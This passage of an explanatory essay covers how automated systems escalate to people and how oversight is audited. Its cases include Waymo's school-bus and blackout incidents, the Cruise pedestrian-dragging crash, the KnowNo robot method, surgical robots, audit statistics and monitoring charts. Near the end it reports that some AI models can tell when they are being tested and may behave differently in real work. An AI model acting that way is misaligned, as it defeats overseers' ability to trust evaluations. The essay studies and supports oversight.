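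This arrangement satisfies the inequality by lengthening the left side, because a car that has stopped safely can wait for an answer. The answer still has to be right. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted an assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it too, and nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

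Up to that point, the car had done what a designer would want. It detected a doubtful case, chose a safe fallback and requested help from a person, who then released it with one wrong answer. Waymo designs its software to reject unsafe suggestions, but that check can't help when the bad advice is about the fact the software couldn't determine. A safer rule would require more evidence to release the car than to keep it waiting, because waiting for a bus that turns out to be parked delays the car by only a minute. One assistant could be enough to keep it waiting, while releasing it might require a second assistant or a clear view of the stop arms folding in.

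### The San Francisco power cut

Remote staff can be overwhelmed when cars across a fleet need help with the same problem at once. This happened to Waymo during the blackout of December 20, 2025, when its cars sent too many requests to confirm dark traffic lights. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so the software could usually handle them.

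The cars that waited did harm by standing still. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports from a March hearing that city officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One car could account for several of those stops, and Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

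People had to retrieve cars in person in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' routes to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives these figures in its account of the hearing. Waymo would not tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had relative to the size of its fleet. City officials also complained that the company was slow to respond, taking almost an hour in one case.

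A hundred cars that stop at dark junctions at once can block the roads an ambulance needs. Designers had thought stopping was a safe fallback because they pictured only one car. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages, so that they can treat dark signals as expected and cross without asking staff for help. This eliminates requests where human input added little, which is better than hiring enough staff to handle rare surges in requests. It would not help if many cars became uncertain for a new reason, such as rubble in the streets after an earthquake. In that case, the fleet would need a fallback that clears the road, and police and firefighters would need a quick way to move the cars themselves.

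### Construction zones and Waymo's safety record

In the 2026 freeway incidents, the cars made the opposite mistake and kept driving when they should have stopped or asked for help. Waymo's cars had entered closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area 13 times by May, according to federal records cited in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo stopped freeway rides on May 19, recalled about 4,000 cars, and gradually brought the rides back from late July.

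On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that these incidents led to California's freeway ban of November 11 and Waymo's nationwide pause. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that cars had kept entering closures after the corrections made in the spring. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

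These were missed escalations, and more remote staff would not have prevented them, because the software does not request help when it fails to recognize a closure. A trigger based on other information might have worked. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so a road agency could have sent their times and locations directly to the fleet, and the cars could have stayed out regardless of what their cameras showed. Nobody publishes a schedule for highway patrol slowdowns, so the car has to recognize those itself.

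Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58). The company makes this comparison itself, but it publishes its method and uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government.

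The record and the ban don't contradict each other. The comparison uses human crash rates from surface streets, not freeways, so it can't show how Waymo compares with people at freeway speed. The record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents in which a car drives among road workers without hitting anyone, or holds up an ambulance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

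An automated driver can therefore be safer than the average person and still have an operating envelope that is too large. California's response fits that reading. The state barred the cars from freeways but left them on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. They can return to freeways once Waymo shows the state that its corrections work.

### When the fallback did the harm

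On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her partly underneath. It then tried to pull over, reaching more than 7 miles an hour and dragging her about 20 feet before it stopped again with her still under it. She survived with serious injuries.

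The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software's fallback after a side impact was to move the car out of the traffic lane. The car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software lost track of her, and the pull-over routine did not require it to locate her before moving the car.

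A person in the driver's seat would very likely have left the car where it was and got out to look. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a stationary car in a live lane may cause a second crash, but here it was the most dangerous thing the car could do. The software selected this fallback using the same mistaken reading of its surroundings that had created the emergency.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. California had already suspended its driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not at first shown them footage of a car dragging a pedestrian. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

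Designers should give each fallback its own conditions. A car might pull over only if it can account for every person it was tracking just before the impact, and otherwise stay still until someone has checked. That rule will sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a car that pulls over when it detects a collision, whether or not a remote assistant has confirmed it. Pulling over suits most collisions, but the car needs to be able to recognize the exceptions.

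### KnowNo: robots that ask which bowl

A robot in a kitchen has an easier problem, because it can usually stand still while it waits for help. The hard part is asking often enough to avoid mistakes without asking about everything. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), at Princeton and Google DeepMind, proposed a method for this called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works in four steps:

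1. A language model lists several possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, with a last option for "none of these".
2. The model gives each option a probability. In an invented example, the plastic bowl gets 0.48, the metal bowl 0.41 and everything else very little.
3. The robot discards every option below a cut-off, which the designers have set in advance by conformal prediction on example tasks with known answers.
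4. If one action is left, the robot does it. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

With a cut-off of 0.15, both bowls remain as options, so the robot asks the person which one they mean. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", only one option would remain and the robot would go ahead. The number of remaining options determines whether the robot asks, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule for every kind of ambiguity.

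The designer chooses the success rate, and the cut-off follows from it. For tasks with several steps, the method calibrates on whole sequences of actions, because small risks add up. A robot that is right 95 percent of the time at each of five steps gets all five right only about 77 percent of the time if its errors are independent.

Researchers tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen, aiming for correct plans in 85 percent of cases. The robot reached about 87 percent but asked for help in about two-thirds of the trials. Without help, its plans were correct about 60 percent of the time. The researchers had included many ambiguous instructions, so a robot in ordinary use would probably ask less often.

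The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. If the robot's camera doesn't detect the metal bowl, only one option remains and the robot proceeds with confidence, much as Waymo's cars did at the closed ramps.

Later work has mainly tried to cut the number of questions. Mullen and Manocha (2024) combined the language model's probabilities with an estimate of whether each action is possible in the scene in front of the robot. In real-world tests, this reduced requests for help by more than a third at a success rate of 70 percent. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the model look up explanations of safe choices in similar past cases before it answers, which reduced needless questions and made its plans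 safer. Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the approach from language to movement. Their robot arm asks for a demonstration when it becomes uncertain how a person would move, and it asks more often after that person's preferences change.

All of these methods assume that asking a question takes up the person's time and has little other effect. That holds for a robot at a kitchen counter but not for one holding a pan of hot oil. Its designers would also need to specify where it puts the pan while it waits for an answer.

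### Surgical robots

A robot in the middle of an operation may have no such place to stop. Most surgical robots avoid the problem because the surgeon never gives up control. Researchers commonly sort them by level of autonomy:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Steadies or guides the instruments | Controls every movement |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task and starts it |
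| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries one out | Selects or approves the plan, then watches |
| 4. High autonomy | Plans and operates | Supervises |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots that US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86 percent had level 1 autonomy and 6 percent had level 3, the highest level any of them reached.

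Experimental robots have gone further, and surgeons need to step in less. In 2016, Shademan and colleagues reported that their robot STAR had stitched together the intestines of living pigs in open surgery. It did about 60 percent of the work with no adjustment, and people made small corrections to the rest. By 2022, Saeidi and colleagues had used STAR to do the same job in four pigs through small incisions, where the camera's view is narrower and breathing moves the tissue. An operator chose among plans the robot had generated, and the robot then did most of the stitching on its own.

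In July 2025, Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University went on to a longer sequence, the 17-step stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon places clips on a duct and an artery and cuts between the clips. They trained a system called SRT-H on demonstrations of this stage. SRT-H completed it on all eight gallbladders in the test, and nobody intervened. It corrected its own mistakes, such as a missed grasp, about six times per operation. It was slower than an expert surgeon.

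Eight successes in a row are weak evidence that the robot is reliable, because a robot that fails one operation in five would still manage that about 17 percent of the time. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The result shows that a robot can reduce the number of handovers by recovering from its own small errors, but not what a handover would be like on a living patient.

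Whether a surgical robot can safely stop depends on the stage of the operation. Before it has placed any clips on an artery, it can withdraw its instruments and wait. Once the artery is clipped but not yet cut, a pause is usually tolerable. If a clip slips after the robot cuts the artery, the patient bleeds, and freezing and calling for help is close to the worst response. Holding still can also do damage, because an instrument that grips tissue pulls on it as the patient breathes, but letting go may release a vessel that the instrument was holding closed.

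Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analyzed 10,624 adverse event reports about surgeon-controlled robots that US regulators received between 2000 and 2013. In 10.4 percent of the reports, the team had to interrupt the procedure because of a machine fault. They converted to surgery without the robot in 7.3 percent of the reports, restarted the system in 3.1 percent, and postponed the operation in 2.5 percent, with some overlap between the groups. These are shares of reported problems, and the rate across all operations was far lower. In each case, the surgeon had been operating all along and already knew where the instruments were and what came next. Someone supervising a level 4 robot would have to work that out first, like the driver in the ten-second example, and might also need to put on sterile gloves.

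Surgeons can take over more easily when a robot is cutting bone. Some orthopedic robots mill a bone to a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon keeps a finger near a stop button. The bone is clamped in place and does not bleed heavily at the cut, so the surgeon can stop the cutter at almost any point and finish by hand.

In soft-tissue surgery, designers could divide the operation into stages that end in a stable state and let the robot start a stage only if it predicts that it can finish it. Before cutting an artery, for example, the robot would check the clips, and the surgeon would confirm readiness to take over. If something failed after the cut, the robot would fall back on a specific action, such as clamping the vessel until the surgeon has control. Engineers would have to test that action on bleeding tissue as thoroughly as the operation itself, because a misplaced clamp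 could injure the patient, just as Cruise's pull-over injured a pedestrian.

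## Checking that escalation works, and restoring autonomy

An organization usually knows how many cases its system escalates to people, because staff receive them, but that number alone is a poor guide to safety. In a hypothetical example, two systems each receive 1,000 cases and escalate 50. Each would get 45 of the 1,000 wrong if it worked alone.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated, and the system would have been wrong | 40 | 5 |
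| Escalated, but the system would have been right (unneeded escalations) | 10 | 45 |
| Decided alone and wrong (missed escalations) | 5 | 40 |
| Decided alone and right | 945 | 910 |
| Share of all errors that no person saw | 11% | 89% |

Systems A and B each escalate 50 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 5 percent. The cases system A escalates include most of its mistakes, while those system B escalates include only slightly more than the two or three errors expected in 50 cases picked at random.

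A similar gap appeared in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), where an AI agent investigated 60 simulated payments that a fraud model had found hard to classify. A rule sent two of the agent's verdicts to a person. Both were wrong, so both referrals were justified. But the agent also got 19 of the other 58 wrong, so the rule missed about 90 percent of its errors. Half of the sample was fraudulent by design, so the rates would differ on ordinary payments.

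### What to measure

Measuring missed escalations requires two rates. The first is the share of wrong decisions among the cases the system keeps (0.5 percent for A, 4.2 percent for B), which is the risk a patient or customer faces. The second is the share of all errors that no person reviews, which shows how well the triggers work. A very accurate system can have a low first rate even if its triggers catch no errors, but those triggers won't help when its accuracy drops.

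Unneeded escalations make up 20 percent of A's referrals and 90 percent of B's. If reviewers correct every mistake they see, they change the outcome in 80 percent of A's referrals and 10 percent of B's. In practice, a low rate of change may mean that reviewers are receiving easy cases or that they are approving hard ones without reading them. Planting errors among the referrals can show which is happening.

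An average response time can hide a long delay. If 19 requests each get an answer in five minutes and one waits eight hours, the average is about 29 minutes, which is far from any of the actual times. Designers should also record the slowest responses and the requests that nobody answered.

Harm during the wait is the easiest of these to overlook. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. When the software passed on a question beyond its abilities, service quality was statistically indistinguishable from that in chats handled entirely by people. When it passed on a customer who was already upset, the chat took longer and service was worse. Customer ratings also fell by 0.858 points in chats that never reached a person, a loss that a company would miss if it studied only its escalated chats.

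### Auditing the cases nobody escalated

Only a random sample of the cases the system kept can reveal missed escalations. If auditors check 100 of the 950 cases that each system kept in the first example, they have about a 1 percent chance of finding no errors for system B and a 57 percent chance for system A. Checking only cases that look suspicious would not work, because the system has already failed to flag these errors.

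Auditors, like the people who receive escalated cases, should reach their own answer before they see the system's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

Audit results can also adjust the threshold automatically. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a person reviews every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. Suppose an organization wants at most 10 percent of errors to escape and spot-checks 5 percent of the cases above the threshold. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors among all the cases above the threshold, so it raises the threshold by 17 units. Each error found below the threshold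 lowers it by 0.1 units. The increases and decreases balance when exactly 10 percent of errors escape.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although better scores mean fewer reviews. The guarantee assumes that the auditor is always right, and it is weak when errors are rare. With these settings and 100 errors in total, the proven margin around the 10 percent target is more than 20 percentage points.

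Audits use the same staff who handle escalations. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this on past online payments, where the software could approve a group of payments alone only if audits supported it:

| Share of payments audited | Total share that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The software lacked the evidence to take on more payments when there were too few audits, and auditing became the main work when there were too many. The best audit rate differed between datasets, so a designer would have to find it by trial.

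### What a clean audit can prove

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, or 1.2 percent for 250 cases. If the audit does find errors, the same reasoning gives a higher limit.

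| Cases audited | Errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 10% |
| 250 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 250 | 4 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row shows why Utah was right to count Doctronic's 250 reviewed renewals separately for each class of medicines. If 250 reviews were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in those 28 would still be consistent with one wrong renewal in ten.

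The third and fourth rows show the worst results with which Legion Health's psychiatric program could pass its two gates. A program that disagreed with physicians on 3 percent of requests in the long run would pass the first gate about 13 percent of the time, and one that disagreed on 1 percent would fail it about 11 percent of the time. A gate of this size can stop a bad program, but it can't reliably distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

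These limits also assume that future cases resemble the audited ones. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee the current error rate without some assumption of this kind. For example, fraud can take weeks to come to light, so the audit record could be the same whether all recent payments were honest or all were fraudulent.

Deng's remedy is to reserve part of the permitted error rate for a possible rise since the audits. With a 2 percent limit and no allowance for a rise, 149 clean audits are enough. If the error rate may have risen by 1 percentage point since then, 299 are needed. If it may have risen by 2 points, no number of old audits is enough.

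### Why agreement is not correctness

Staged programs often measure errors as disagreements with a clinician, and a high agreement rate can hide complete failure on the cases that matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example with AI "judges", models that grade the output of other AI systems. A judge and a group of clinicians label the same 100 medical notes as safe or unsafe. The judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90. It caught 90 percent of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five.

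This happens in real evaluations too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of advice on children's health in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When asked for a simple pass or fail, the same judges passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

The clinicians may also disagree with one another. In another study, three urologists applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist the researchers treated as correct.

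A better reference standard uses several clinicians who work independently and cannot see the system's answer. They can settle factual disagreements, such as whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care, by checking the note. Where they have defensible differences of judgment, the results should show how the system compares with the range of their views. As in Utah, reviewers can judge only what is in the file, so later outcomes such as hospital admissions are a useful second check.

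### Testing before use

*Replaying past cases* is the easiest test to run, but it must follow the order in which events happened. Deng trained a fraud model on the first 42 days of a payment record, set its thresholds on the next 28 and tested it on the remaining 112. The software could use an audit result only after a realistic delay. It approved about 84 percent of payments on its own, and about 1.4 percent of those were fraudulent, under the limit of 2 percent. A replay cannot show how fraudsters would respond to the new system or how staff would handle live cases.

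*Planted faults* test whether the triggers catch a problem the designer knows is there. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* added 40 invented fraud rings, each with five accounts and six transfers, to its data. A model that checked payments one at a time caught 30 of the 39 planted transfers in the test set. A model that also counted the links between accounts caught all 39, but slightly fewer ordinary frauds. Transfers from the same ring could appear in both the training and test data, so the result doesn't show that the second model would detect a new ring.

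Planted faults should include omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered AI-written medical notes and gave them to eight kinds of AI judge. The judges were good at spotting added or changed facts but did little better than chance at spotting missing ones.

*Unannounced drills*, such as the takeover drills described earlier, test the people. Anthropic also ran such a drill when it replaced a routine request with a dangerous command, and replaying past cases could not have revealed the weakness it found.

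The trigger itself needs a separate test because a trigger that never fires looks the same as a system that never needs help. The fraud agent's instructions listed escalation as one of three possible verdicts, but the agent did not escalate any of the 60 hard cases. A test on known hard cases exposes this immediately. Testers should also cut off the data that a trigger uses, stop the monitor, and leave a request unanswered to see whether it reaches the second person. At Citigroup, cutting off the data could have shown that a missing index price disabled the warning about the size of the whole order.

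The organization has to repeat these tests when any part changes, including a supplier's model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed rose from 9 to 79 percent when only its instructions changed.

### Detecting gradual change

A system that passed every test can deteriorate so slowly that no single week looks unusual. A *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects this by adding up small excesses over time.

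Suppose auditors check 100 randomly chosen unescalated cases each week and normally find two errors. The organization wants to know if that rate doubles.

1. Choose a slack, usually half the increase worth detecting. A rise from two errors to four is an increase of two, so the slack is one.
2. Each week, add the errors found to the running total and subtract three (the normal two plus the slack).
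3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero, so that a good month does not cancel out a later problem.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, here five.

| Week | Errors found | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 3 = 5 | 5, alarm |

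When errors average a steady two a week, this chart gives a false alarm about once every four years. If the rate doubles, the chart takes about five weeks on average to raise the alarm. A simpler rule, which raises the alarm when a single week has seven or more errors, gives false alarms about as rarely but takes about nine weeks to detect the doubling.

A stricter alarm level gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a problem. *KAISEN* (2026) tested charts of this kind on disease-prediction models by introducing 48 shifts in how evenly the models performed across groups of patients. At one setting, the charts caught 40 of the shifts after about 3,000 patients on average and gave 27 false alarms. A stricter setting gave no false alarms but reacted later, which leaves more patients exposed to a faulty model. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection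 AI* (2025) used the method to detect a drop in the share of cancers found, with few false alarms.

An alarm may mean that the system has changed, the cases have changed, or the auditors have become stricter. Rerunning the system on a fixed set of old cases helps narrow down the cause. If it still gets the same ones right, a change in the cases or the auditors is the more likely explanation.

### Narrowing the envelope or suspending the system

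After an alarm, the organization can stop the system altogether or stop it from handling one class of cases. The second option keeps the system's benefits for other cases, but it works only if the fault is confined to that class and there is a reliable way to identify which cases belong to it.

California's freeway ban on Waymo meets the second condition because a map shows where the freeways are. A ban on entering closed construction zones would have relied on the ability that had failed. If nobody knows the cause, or if the fault is in the triggers that every case depends on, it is safer to suspend the whole system, provided stopping is itself safe.

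Regulators need the legal power to restrict automated systems as well as shut them down. When Cruise's driverless cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, California could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to a California State Assembly document. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Rules the state approved in April 2026 let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents, but each remaining car is as likely to fail as before, so restricting where the cars operate is better when the fault depends on location.

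### Giving authority back

The system should regain its authority only after someone has found the cause and shown that the fix works. Waymo's two freeway halts in 2026 show the difference between installing a fix and proving that it works. The first was to last until the company had installed a software update (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). The second, the DMV's November restriction, stays until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026).

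Such a demonstration should count relevant situations rather than miles, because even a million miles of open freeway would provide no evidence of how the cars handle closures. If cars had entered one closure in every 200 they met (an invented rate), they would need to meet about 600 without entering any to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will continue testing with trained specialists, so it can still gather evidence during the ban.

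Software that makes decisions on paper can run in *shadow mode*, where it produces answers that have no effect while people decide the real cases. Engineers should test the fix on the cases that failed and on others not used to develop it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on such cases, with assessors who do not know which version produced each answer. They also advise agreeing in advance which results would lead to reversing the release. If the change switches off a monitor, the team should first check that the fallback works without it.

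The standard for resuming should be stricter than the standard for stopping, as with the hospital robot described earlier. Suppose a program loses authority when its measured error rate exceeds 4 percent and regains it when the rate falls below 4 percent. With 100 audited cases a week, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 2 percentage points, so a program with a true rate of 4 percent would keep losing and regaining authority. The organization could instead restore authority only if the program makes no more than nine errors in 400 shadow cases. A program with a true rate of 4 percent would pass that test less than 5 percent of the time.

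Authority can then return in stages, starting with the cases where a mistake does least harm and is easiest to undo. In California, the manufacturer of a new driverless vehicle tests it with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry the public. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

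### Can a good record earn autonomy?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, extends this idea to AI agents. Its companion report on managing agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. As an agent proves reliable, its operator can relax approval requirements, so greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should base these changes on performance data instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance.

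This is a sensible rule for common mistakes, because auditing a few thousand decisions can show how often they occur. It also gives operators a reason to keep the records audits need. But the record has to describe the agent now in use. The same report warns that an agent that retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when approved, and recommends monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports. The main Consensus document adds that some models can tell when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test may not continue in real work.

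A good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. An agent that has made 10,000 decisions without a disaster could still have a disaster rate of 3 in 10,000. At a million decisions a year, that rate would mean about 300 disasters.

The same problem limits what California's test miles can show. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have one crash with serious injuries or deaths every 4.7 million miles. A new fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show at 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A 50,000-mile test can expose frequent faults, but it covers about a hundredth of the average distance between serious crashes for human drivers.

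A fault that only a particular event can trigger will not show up in ordinary operation, however long the system runs. The fault in Knight Capital's old trading code did no harm for seven years, but that record was no evidence that the router was safe. A test that deliberately switched on the old code would have exposed the fault. For actions that could destroy a firm or kill many people, operators should therefore keep the hard stops and the caps on total losses, however good the record becomes. They should use the record to relax approval only where mistakes are small, reversible and frequent enough to be counted.
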